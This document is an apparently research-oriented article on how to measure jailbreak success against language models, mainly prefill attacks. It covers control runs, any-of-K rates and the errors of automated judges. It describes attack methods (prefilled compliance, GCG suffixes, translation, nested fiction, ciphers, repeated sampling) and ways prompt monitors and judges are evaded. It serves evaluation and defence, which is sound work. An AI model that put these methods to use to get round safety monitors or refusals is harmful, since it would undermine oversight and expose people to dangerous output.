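Yang and colleagues then forced models to start their reasoning with a single safety-related token. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe responses fell from 49.20% to 20.13% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.38% to 4.47% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Longer safety phrases, of up to eight tokens, did not work consistently better. Qi and colleagues similarly made base models safer by prefilling their responses with a few words of refusal, and neither method changed the models' parameters.

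The token's position mattered here too. Yang and colleagues trained an artificial token to encourage safe responses and placed it at the start of the response, which reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's rate on StrongReject to 2.2%. A token trained for the front of the prompt instead gave a rate of 41.9%, slightly worse than using no token.

The drop in the refusal signal is less useful for comparing models. Relative to its chat counterpart, the 7-billion-parameter model had a much smaller drop than the other model, but it gave more unsafe responses. The comparison may be imperfect because the 7-billion-parameter model was built on a mathematics model from the same family, not on the chat model it was compared with. Forcing the opening tokens gives better evidence that the opening affects safety than the size of the drop does.

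### What a monitor of the prompt can detect

A prefill doesn't change what the model computes over the prompt, whereas a prompt-based jailbreak can, in ways that vary between jailbreaks. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that GCG suffixes work mainly by influencing the last chat-template tokens before the response. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), several kinds of jailbreak weaken a model's refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful, though persuasive prompts can sometimes make it represent the request as harmless.

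A model can recognise harm without refusing because its harm and refusal signals are partly independent. *HARC* (2026) reports that these signals diverge most in the late layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It also hypothesises that some successful prompt-based jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. A prefill acts after the prompt, and in Kwon's experiments it defeated refusal without changing either signal in the prompt.

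A prefill does not affect monitors (separate classifiers that screen requests for harm) that read only the prompt, because their input stays the same. If such a monitor catches 70 of 100 harmful requests without the attack, it catches the same 70 and misses the same 30 with it.

Kwon's probe flagged every harmful AdvBench request in the attacked set and none of the ordinary harmless instructions. But on unsafe requests from XSTest, which have a different style, its average score was only 0.49, compared with 0.97 on AdvBench. It also flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless requests, which are written to sound alarming. Training the probe on a wider mix of harmful requests raised its scores on XSTest's unsafe requests, but it then flagged 64% of the harmless ones. The perfect result on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence of how the probe would do on requests from other sources.

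The same reasoning applies to the classifier that Fang and colleagues tested, which often mistook prefilled attacks for harmless requests. If it read only the user's request, the prefill cannot have caused those mistakes.

Changing the prompt can mislead a monitor that would otherwise work. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), Doda examined jailbreak prompts that a probe at the last token had missed. Where the original request still appeared word for word in the prompt, the probe's highest score over that request was 0.998 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but its score at the last token was 0.174. The last-token scores are low partly because Doda looked only at prompts the probe had missed. The original request was also identifiable in only 87 of 250 of these prompts. But harmful requests without a jailbreak kept a high score at the last token, so the text added around the request is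 a likely cause of the drop.

A hybrid attack loses the guarantee for the same reason, as does a monitor that measures after the response has started. Kwon's measure of harm at the first position of the response fell from 2.80 without the attack to 0.22 with it. Forcing an innocuous phrase there lowered it further, to −0.82, so the measure mostly reflected the words at that position and could not identify an attack.

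A monitor can still detect a harmful response later in the text. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and read the model's hidden states at those tokens. Harmful and harmless responses were much easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens than at the tokens the model had generated, and the difference grew as the response went on.

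## Choosing control runs and counting attempts

Language models sometimes answer harmful requests without any attack, especially when someone sends the same request many times. To find out how much a prefill adds, a tester needs a control run, which uses the same requests and the same number of attempts but no prefill. The comparison works best if the tester makes the choices in this order:

1. Fix the base requests, the sampling settings and the number of responses to each request.
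2. Run the requests without a prefill and collect that number of responses.
3. Run them again with the prefill, and change nothing else.

A tester who sets the number of attempts after seeing the attack's results can keep adding attempts until the success rate looks high. The control and attack runs also need the same sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token. If the control ran at zero and the attack at 1, the temperature could account for part of any difference in their results.

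*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses paired runs of this kind for prompt-based jailbreaks, with the same hazards, judges and grading criteria in both. Its summary figure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without the attack − share of safe responses under attack

The gap measures how much safety a model loses under attack, which is different from how safe it is. Suppose an attack lowers Model A's share of safe responses from 95% to 60% and Model B's from 50% to 40%. Model B has the smaller gap, 10 points against 35, but it gives more harmful responses in both runs. Readers therefore need both rates as well as the difference.

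Models with a reasoning stage need a separate control for each place where the attack puts its prefill. Struppek and colleagues sent 179 harmful requests to the largest DeepSeek-R1 model 115 times each without a prefill. The model gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests when it reasoned first, and to 14% when the testers made it skip the reasoning stage. They counted harmful reasoning as a success even if the final answer was a refusal, which may explain much of the difference. An attack that skips the reasoning should be compared with a control that also skips it, so that the effect of skipping is not confused with the effect of the prefill.

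### What one response per request misses

Many studies run the control only once per request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how far a single response can be trusted. Larsen sent 876 unmodified harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that set the sequence of random choices). A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

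Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label for a single response matched the label from the whole set of responses 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at a temperature of zero and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between runs, which Larsen attributes to small differences in hardware arithmetic and to noise in the judge. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so labels are less stable for datasets that contain many of them.

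Larsen recommends ten responses per request when a test combines several temperatures. Ten are enough to show how a model usually responds, but an any-of-K rate depends on rare responses. If a model refuses a request 99 times in 100, its label is very stable, but an attacker with 115 attempts would still probably get an answer.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much repeated attempts can raise the measured success rate. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a success. They then collected 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. A keyword check found at least one success for 100% of the requests, a trained classifier for 80%, and a language model following a written rubric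 for 50%. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%.

The judges' scores differ widely, but even the manual figure is far above zero. A jailbreak that reached 50% on this model with 100 attempts, under the same rubric, would have done no better than asking repeatedly, but it would have seemed to add 50 percentage points over the one-response control.

A small sample can easily miss a weakness of this size. Suppose each of the 50 requests has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt. A control with one response per request would find no successes about 61% of the time. With 100 responses per request, it would find at least one success for about 63% of the requests.

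### Four ways to turn responses into a rate

When an attack has several strategies and variants, the same set of responses can produce very different rates. Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if the judge counts the response to request r, with variant v of strategy a, as a success, and 0 otherwise. Let R be the number of requests. The one-shot rate of a single variant is the average over requests:

One-shot rate = (1/R) Σᵣ S(r, a, v)

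Struppek and colleagues gave each strategy five variants and counted a request as a success if any of the five worked. In the formula, "max" takes the largest value, which is 1 if at least one variant succeeded:

Any-of-5 rate of strategy a = (1/R) Σᵣ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)

They calculated this for all 23 strategies and reported the highest result:

Best-strategy rate = maxₐ [ (1/R) Σᵣ maxᵥ S(r, a, v) ]

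They also reported the share of requests for which any variant of any strategy worked:

All-strategies rate = (1/R) Σᵣ maxₐ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)

The best-strategy rate describes an attacker who uses the same strategy on every request and tries five variants of it. The all-strategies rate describes an attacker who tries all five variants of all 23 strategies on each request. Only one of those 115 attempts has to work, so this rate can never be lower than the best-strategy rate. Both rates allow several attempts per request, so neither gives the chance that a single prefill will work.

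In this study, variant 1 for one request is also worded differently from variant 1 for another. For 20 of the strategies, a helper model wrote five new prefills for each request. For the other three strategies, a program made the prefills by altering text the helper model had written.

The same name can refer to different formulas for these rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some papers use "Top-1" for an any-of-K rate and others for the rate of the single best prompt. Both rates tend to rise with the number of options, so a reader needs to know that number as well as the name.

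An any-of-K rate also assumes that the attacker can recognise a useful response among the K. This may be a small problem in practice. When Chouldechova and colleagues used a separate scoring model to pick one response for the judge to assess, the rate was only modestly lower than when the judge assessed them all.

### Grouping the control in the same way

As the matching control for the all-strategies rate, Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without a prefill and counted the request as a success if any response was harmful.

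The best-strategy rate needs more care because chance can raise the highest of 23 results. Struppek and colleagues divided the 115 control responses to each request into 23 groups of five, as if each group were a strategy. They calculated each group's any-of-5 rate across all the requests and reported the highest. For the largest DeepSeek-R1, the highest group rate was 54%, compared with 83% for all 115 responses.

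The groups differ only by chance, but choosing the best one still raises the result. As an invented example, suppose each of 179 requests has a 50% chance of producing at least one success in five unaided responses. A typical group would have a rate of 50%, while the best of 23 groups would average about 57%. If a tester compared the best strategy with an ordinary group, some of the apparent benefit of prefilling could come from having picked the best strategy. Comparing it with the best group is fairer and probably slightly strict, because if a strategy is truly much better than the others, little of its lead comes from luck.

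The same 115 responses can also give an any-of-5 control without picking a winner. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe a formula from research on code generation that does this. If c of the n responses to a request were successes, the chance that a random group of K contains at least one of them is:

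1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. If a request has one success in 115 responses, a random group of five has a 5 ÷ 115, or 4.3%, chance of including it. Averaging these chances over the requests gives the any-of-5 rate expected from five unaided attempts. Reporting this average beside the best group's rate would show how much choosing that group raised the success rate.

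Another way to avoid the bias is to choose the strategy on one set of requests and measure its success rate on a different set. Luck on the first set then doesn't affect the reported figure. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the two procedures as measuring different quantities, though papers often call both results an attack success rate.

### How successes accumulate

If a model has a chance p of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is:

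1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), the chance of at least one success is about 5% for 5 attempts, 69% for 115 and 98% for 392. The chance rises only because the attacker makes more attempts; the model is equally vulnerable on each one.

The formula holds only if p is the same for every attempt and the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect another. The second condition fails almost completely at a temperature of zero, because the model gives nearly the same response every time. It also fails for attacks that use each response to revise the next attempt. If an attacker tries prefills with different chances of success, (1 − p)ᴷ has to be replaced with the product of their chances of failure.

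Requests also differ in difficulty, which can greatly change the result. In the invented example below, both sets of requests have an average success rate of 1% per attempt. Every request in the even set has that rate, while in the uneven set one request in ten has a 10% rate and the model always refuses the rest.

| Attempts per request | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 4% |
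| 115 | 69% | 10% |
| 392 | 98% | 10% |

The two sets have the same one-shot rate, so that rate can't be used to predict an any-of-115 rate. Putting the average chance into the formula would give 69% for both.

Estimating a separate chance for each request avoids this error but can make the predicted rate too low. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated chance of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. Feng and colleagues measured this effect with three prompt-based jailbreaks, two models and two judges, on 159 requests from the HarmBench dataset. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the any-of-1,000 rate. The predictions differed from the true rate by 12.0 percentage points on average and were never too high.

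They got better predictions by assuming that the chances across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Their preferred formula starts from the measured any-of-n rate and extends it to a larger number of attempts, N:

Any-of-N rate ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n ÷ N)^α

α comes from fitting the curve to the results. It is small when many requests have almost no chance of success, and extra attempts then add new successes slowly. For example, if the any-of-100 rate were 60% and α were 0.4, the predicted any-of-1,000 rate would be about 84%. This approach cut the average error to 1.7 points. The fitted value applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced it, so a tester can't carry it over from a prompt-based jailbreak to a prefill.

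More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues apply the same formula to false alarms. If a judge flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a model that never helps would still have an any-of-115 rate of 69%. A control run with the same number of attempts can reveal the problem, because its rate would be inflated too.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, use the opposite rule to filter out such errors. They count a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict all k times they ask it. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 test configurations, though the prompt set was small. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from randomness in the judge. An all-of-k rate measures how consistently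 an attack passes the judge and falls as k rises, whereas an any-of-K rate measures whether the attack ever works and rises with K.

### Comparisons with unequal attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 comparison of two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In that comparison, Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, which changes the sampling settings, and 0.31 for GCG, which searches for optimised suffixes. They concluded that their method was more effective.

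The two attacks had very different numbers of attempts. For each request, Huang and colleagues tried 49 combinations of sampling settings and collected eight responses from each. They used a scoring model to select the most promising of these 392 responses, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and collected a single response using the final suffix. Therefore, 0.89 is close to the rate at which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 is the success rate for a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its search worked.

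To test the effect of sampling settings, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses per request under each combination of settings. The one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from almost zero to a small positive chance. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot rate, but the requests that gained a small chance of success greatly increased the any-of-49 rate.

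Chouldechova and colleagues also examined a study in which Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Chu and colleagues tried each jailbreak about 50 times per request but ran the control only once. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the control had a success rate of 0.31 and the best jailbreak reached 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the model without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and reached 0.83. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 0.6 on this model.

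This result doesn't prove that the jailbreaks were useless, because the two studies used different judges and some of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, so the resampling run is partly an attack through the sampling settings. Still, resampling is easy and needs no special wording, so a new method that can't beat it adds little. To isolate the effect of a prefill, a tester still needs a control run at the same temperature as the attack.

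Giving attacks different numbers of attempts can also reverse their ranking. On the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Attack | Original attempts | Original rate | Revised attempts | Revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | One response | 32% | Five responses | 66% |
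| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five revisions | 64% | One search of up to five revisions | 16% |

The rewriting attack led by 32 points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the revised one. The revised test also gave it fewer starting points, so the change can't be due only to the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance. They also warn that rewriting takes more computation for the same number of responses, because it makes extra calls to a model to revise and check its prompts.

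DeepInception's results are also consistent with some requests being harder than others. If every request had the same 32% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts would have produced at least one success for about 85% of requests, well above the 66% observed.

Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts, which one ranks higher can depend on that number. Feng and colleagues found that randomly altering letters in a request had a lower success rate on a single attempt against GPT-4.1 mini than suffixes written by a trained model. By 15 attempts it had overtaken them, and at 1,000 attempts it led 93% to 75%. A comparison at one value of K may therefore not hold at another. Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, for both the attack and the control, avoids choosing a single value.

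### Variant sensitivity and union coverage

Studies often test many versions of an attack and report only the best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure compares the best variant with the average:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

It is zero if all the variants work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests for which at least one variant succeeded. The table below shows invented results for four prefill variants, each tried once on five requests.

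| Request | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Any variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | Success | – | – | Success |
| B | Success | – | – | Success | Success |
| C | Success | – | – | – | Success |
| D | – | Success | – | – | Success |
| E | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Rate** | 60% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The best rate is 60% and the mean is 30%, so the Variant Sensitivity Measure is (60 − 30) ÷ 60, or 0.5. Union coverage is 80%, because Variant 2 succeeds on request D, where Variant 1 fails. Calculating union coverage requires the result for each request, not just the rates in the bottom row. If Variant 2 had succeeded on requests A and B instead, its rate would still be 40%, but union coverage would be 60%.

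Maple and colleagues tested the measures on two prompt-based jailbreaks, one of which teaches the model a cipher and then sends the request in that cipher. They tried 36 settings of the cipher jailbreak on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The best setting had a rate of 81%, against a mean of 16%, which gives a Variant Sensitivity Measure of 0.80. Union coverage was 100%. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best setting reached 17%, but union coverage was 43%.

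One objection is that the best rate matters most, because a capable attacker will use the best variant. Maple and colleagues accept that it should still be reported, but they respond that an attacker can also switch between variants, and a defender who blocks only the best one may leave many requests exposed.

Both measures depend on which variants the tester includes. Removing the useless Variant 3 from the table raises the mean to 40% and lowers the Variant Sensitivity Measure to 0.33, even though the attack is just as dangerous. Maple and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report every variant they tested and its success rate. This matters for prefills because a tester can produce any number of weak variants.

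Union coverage, like any other any-of-K rate, can rise just because there are more attempts. Struppek and colleagues' all-strategies rate is the union coverage of 115 prefills, and they used 115 unaided queries as the control. Maple and colleagues compared one response from the best cipher setting with 36 responses from all the settings together, so some of the increase from 81% to 100% could have come from the extra attempts alone. Running the best setting 36 times on each request would show how much the variety of settings added.

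## Deciding whether a response counts as a success

A jailbreak succeeds when the model gives the harmful help sought in the base request. Most studies produce more responses than people can read, so researchers usually leave this decision to an automatic judge. The choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate on the same responses from almost zero to nearly 100%.

### What the three kinds of judge test

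The simplest judge is a string match, which searches a response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. Xue and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Kwon all used this method. It takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it tests only for the absence of certain words, so a response that repeats the question or turns into nonsense can count as a success.

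A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples to recognise harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier, a version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, takes the base request and the response as input and classifies whether the response carries out the request. Moderation classifiers instead test whether a text is harmful in general. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can contain abusive language without answering the request, and that a dangerous answer can use neutral language.

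The third kind of judge is a general language model that follows a written rubric. Some rubrics require a single verdict, while others combine the answers to several narrower questions, such as whether the tested model refused and how specific its answer was.

Nguyen and colleagues applied one judge of each kind to eight prompt-based jailbreaks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model. One jailbreak translates the request into a language with little training text, such as Zulu, and translates the response back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% under the string match, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the rubric. It ranked first of the eight under the string match and the classifier, and last under the rubric.

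Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, one of the models. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. But the classifier was sometimes stricter than the rubric. It gave DeepInception, the attack that uses nested fiction, a success rate of 0%, while the rubric gave it 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their rubric judge against human labels, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right.

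*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automated scoring methods with human ratings. Five people scored 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks, and their scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. On average, string matching overestimated the human score by 0.484, the HarmBench classifier by 0.013 and the StrongREJECT rubric by 0.012, while OpenAI's moderation classifier underestimated it by 0.161. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, string matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so it tended to place less harmful attacks higher.

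Mu compared six newer judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. On the first set, the HarmBench classifier matched the human labels 88.3% of the time and the StrongREJECT rubric 89.5%. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best at 92.3%. That dataset and JADES come from the same developers, which may have helped JADES, but it also did best on the second set.

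Accuracy can be misleading when successes are rare. In the second set, 73 of 330 responses were successes, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would be right 77.9% of the time. A judge using the JailbreakBench rubric, which gives a single verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real.

The model that applies the rubric also matters. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave a short rubric to three general models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. They caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses in a set of 596, while the HarmBench classifier caught 97.4%. Mu's rubric judges used a 27-billion-parameter model and did far better. The two studies also differed in their rubrics and data, and Gao did not tune the wording, so model size may not fully explain the difference. But knowing only that a language model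 judged the responses is not enough to assess a success rate.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found that four trained judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did only slightly better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses. The sample contained only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded plain refusals, the easiest responses to judge. The same four judges would therefore probably do better on everything a model produces. The result is still relevant to token injection, which produces many responses that are neither plain refusals nor full answers.

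### The StrongREJECT score

The StrongREJECT set of harmful requests comes with its own method of scoring responses, in which a judge model answers three questions about each one. It sets r to 1 if the response is a refusal and to 0 otherwise. It then rates how specific the response is, s, and how convincing it is, c, each from 1 to 5. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues give, the score is:

Score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

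The two ratings add up to between 2 and 10, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 gives a score between 0 and 1. The ratings in this table are invented.

| Response | r | s | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 1 | Any | Any | 0 |
| A vague answer | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 |
| A specific answer | 0 | 5 | 4 | 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 |

Under the rubric, a response with no specific, helpful information counts as a refusal, even if it is polite and willing. Warnings and disclaimers usually don't lower the score. When in doubt, the judge should give the higher rating. The judge doesn't test whether the instructions would work, so a convincing answer can still be wrong.

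To turn StrongREJECT scores into an attack success rate, the evaluator has to choose a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. The success rate can differ from the mean score, although both are between 0 and 1. With this threshold, a mean of 0.5 corresponds to a success rate of 50% if half of the responses score 1 and the rest score 0, but to a rate of zero if every response scores exactly 0.5.

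Arithmetic mistakes can also change which responses count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues note that an earlier write-up of their experiments left out the step that rescales the ratings. If a program averaged the raw ratings, every response that wasn't a refusal would score at least 1 and pass a threshold of 0.5.

### How a prefill misleads a judge

Some string-matching judges check for a refusal only at the start of the response. If the prefill agrees to help and the evaluator gives such a judge the prefill joined to the model's own text, the judge counts a success even when the model's text begins "Actually, I can't do that." The success rate will be 100% whatever the model writes. To detect this, the evaluator can attach the prefill to a few known refusals and check whether the judge wrongly counts any of them as successes.

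A model may follow the prefill for a sentence and then refuse, or it may give most of a harmful answer before refusing. Usually only the second response should count as a success. A string match for refusal phrases counts both as failures if it searches the whole text, and both as successes if it searches only the opening.

Other judges can make the same mistake. In a manual check of a trained judge, *MetaBreak* (2025) found that some of the successes the judge had missed were harmful answers that ended with an abrupt refusal. Gao tested the effect of refusal wording by adding one refusing sentence before otherwise unchanged responses that each judge had correctly labelled harmful. The three general models reversed 39% to 88% of their verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. Because the added sentence came at the start, the experiment is only indirect evidence about refusals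 at the end.

An evaluator can find these cases by splitting each response at its first refusal phrase and judging the earlier part separately. If the verdict on that part differs from the verdict on the whole response, a person should read it.

After a prefill, a model may write a few sentences and stop. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) found in *From Threat to Tool* that responses to a fixed prefill averaged 154.5 tokens and 7.2 sentences. Responses to their own attack, which inserts text when a refusal becomes likely and discourages early endings, averaged 245.4 tokens and 17.1 sentences.

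A short response with no refusal phrase passes a string match even if it gives almost no help. Chae and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that rubric judges can differ widely on such responses.

| Dataset | Fixed prefill: StrongREJECT | Fixed prefill: GPT-4o | Their attack: StrongREJECT | Their attack: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 28.0% | 71.0% | 64.0% | 73.0% |
| HarmBench | 12.5% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 63.1% |
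| AdvBench | 27.1% | 74.2% | 91.4% | 93.9% |

On JailbreakBench, Chae and colleagues' attack beats the fixed prefill by 36 points when scored with StrongREJECT and by 2 points when scored with GPT-4o. Response length is a plausible reason for the gap, since answers without detail get low StrongREJECT scores, but Chae and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The evaluator can detect early endings by recording the length of each response and whether it stopped at the model's end marker or at the test's token limit. A response that reached the limit might have gone on to give a full answer. The judge may also have a limit. Gao's judges read only the first 512 tokens, so they would miss any harmful content after that.

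Some prefills contain scrambled text or stray symbols, and the model may continue in the same incoherent style. String matching counts the result as a success because it contains no refusal. Trained classifiers can also misjudge such output. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the classifier flagged responses made up entirely of special tokens, until the researchers filtered them out. A judge can also make the opposite error and miss harmful instructions written with odd spelling or punctuation.

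Struppek and colleagues ran a simple automatic clean-up on responses of this kind before judging them. This is reasonable if an attacker could easily do the same, but the evaluator should also report the success rate without the clean-up. If the two rates differ greatly, a person needs to read the responses that account for the difference.

**Harmful reasoning before a refusal.** A model with a reasoning stage may write harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. A judge that reads only the final answer misses the harmful text, and a judge that reads both as one text may give too much weight to the refusal. Scoring the two separately shows where the harmful text is. Whether harmful text in the reasoning alone should count as a success depends on the threat model, which a judge can't decide.

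### Whether the judge should see the prefill

The attacker wrote the prefill, so it shouldn't count as the model's output. The risk of miscounting is greatest when the prefill contains part of the answer, as in the test by Qi and colleagues that used the opening tokens of real harmful answers. Suppose a prefill gives the first two steps of a harmful method, and the model adds a sentence of encouragement and stops. A judge that reads the prefill and continuation together may count this as a success, although the model added nothing harmful.

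Hiding the prefill from the judge avoids this error, but the judge could then rate a harmful continuation as vague or incoherent. The model's text may start in the middle of a sentence or at the third item of a list, and make little sense alone.

One compromise is to show the judge the prefill, marked as text the model didn't write, and tell it to score only what follows, but the judge may not ignore the prefill. A safer procedure is to judge the model's text alone for the main result and the joined text for comparison. The evaluator should also run the judge on the prefill alone. If the prefill passes, a success on the joined text isn't evidence that the model complied.

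Even a judge that never sees the prefill can credit the model with content from it, because the model may repeat that content in its response. If the prefill names a chemical and the model repeats the name, the judge cannot identify the prefill as the source. Checking the response for passages repeated from the prefill will catch direct copying but not paraphrase.

### FAR.AI's two judges

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI used two judges that received the base request and the model's text, but not the prefill. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, followed a custom policy to rate how much a response would help with the harmful activity, from 0 to 5. The researchers divided this rating by 5 to get a score from 0 to 1. Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter model, only classified each response as harmful (1) or harmless (0).

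A response counted as a success if it scored at least 0.8, which corresponds to a rating of 4 or 5 from GPT-OSS-Safeguard. For their main results, Struppek and colleagues used the lower of the two judges' scores, so both judges had to accept the same response. A rule this strict filters out many responses that merely fail to refuse.

The choice of rule matters because these two judges can disagree widely. *MultiBreak* (2026) tested a set of multi-turn jailbreaks and found that the success rates measured by the two judges differed by about 30% on two models. If one judge accepts 90% of responses and the other accepts 60%, the share that both accept will be between 50% and 60%, depending on how much their verdicts overlap.

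Struppek and colleagues describe the combined rate as a conservative lower bound. It can't be higher than either judge's own rate, but it can be higher than the true rate if both judges make the same mistake. Schwinn and colleagues found shared mistakes like this on several of the requests they studied, where their four judges agreed almost unanimously but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Struppek and colleagues read some responses themselves and found a few errors in each direction, which did not seem to change the overall pattern. They did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct.

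The study's most debatable choice was to count harmful reasoning as a success even if the final answer was a refusal. When prefills were placed at the start of the reasoning, successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and several other models produced nearly all the harmful content in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal. GPT-OSS, by contrast, usually gave a brief reason for refusing in its reasoning and then refused in the final answer.

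The argument for counting such responses is that the attacker gets the information. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, and a later refusal doesn't remove it. Struppek and colleagues also found that the harmful reasoning was usually well organised, often as numbered steps or working code.

There are good arguments against counting harmful reasoning as a success when the final answer is a refusal. If a company hosts the model and hides its reasoning, the user sees only the refusal. The reasoning may also mention harmful details while the model works out why it should refuse, and a judge could mistake these for help. A success rate that counts reasoning isn't comparable with one from a study that judged only final answers, or with the rate of a model that has no reasoning stage.

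The argument for counting harmful reasoning is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, where it depends on how much of the reasoning the service shows. Reporting one rate for the final answer and another for the whole response lets readers use the rate that fits their threat model.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let a be the true success rate, the share of responses that meet the definition of success. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it labels as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures it labels as successes.

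Out of all responses, a share a are real successes, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them. The remaining 1 − a are real failures, and the judge wrongly accepts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives the rate that the judge will report on average:

Expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that one judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, each model has a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both.

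| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | (0.90 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.80 | (0.76 + 0.84) ÷ 2 = 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |

Model A appears 14 points more vulnerable because the judge accepts its responses more readily. This error can also reverse a ranking. If the true rates were 45% for Model A and 55% for Model B, the measured rates would be about 57% and 49%.

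Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, which had a way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for harmful help. They rarely made this mistake with other models.

The same problem can affect a comparison between an attack and its control run. Most failures without a prefill are plain refusals, which are easy to judge, but many failures with a prefill are half-answers or late refusals. Suppose the prefill has no real effect and the true success rate is 5% in both runs. If the TPR is 0.90 in both, but the FPR is 0.01 without the prefill and 0.20 with it, the reported success rate will rise from about 5% to 24%.

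If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

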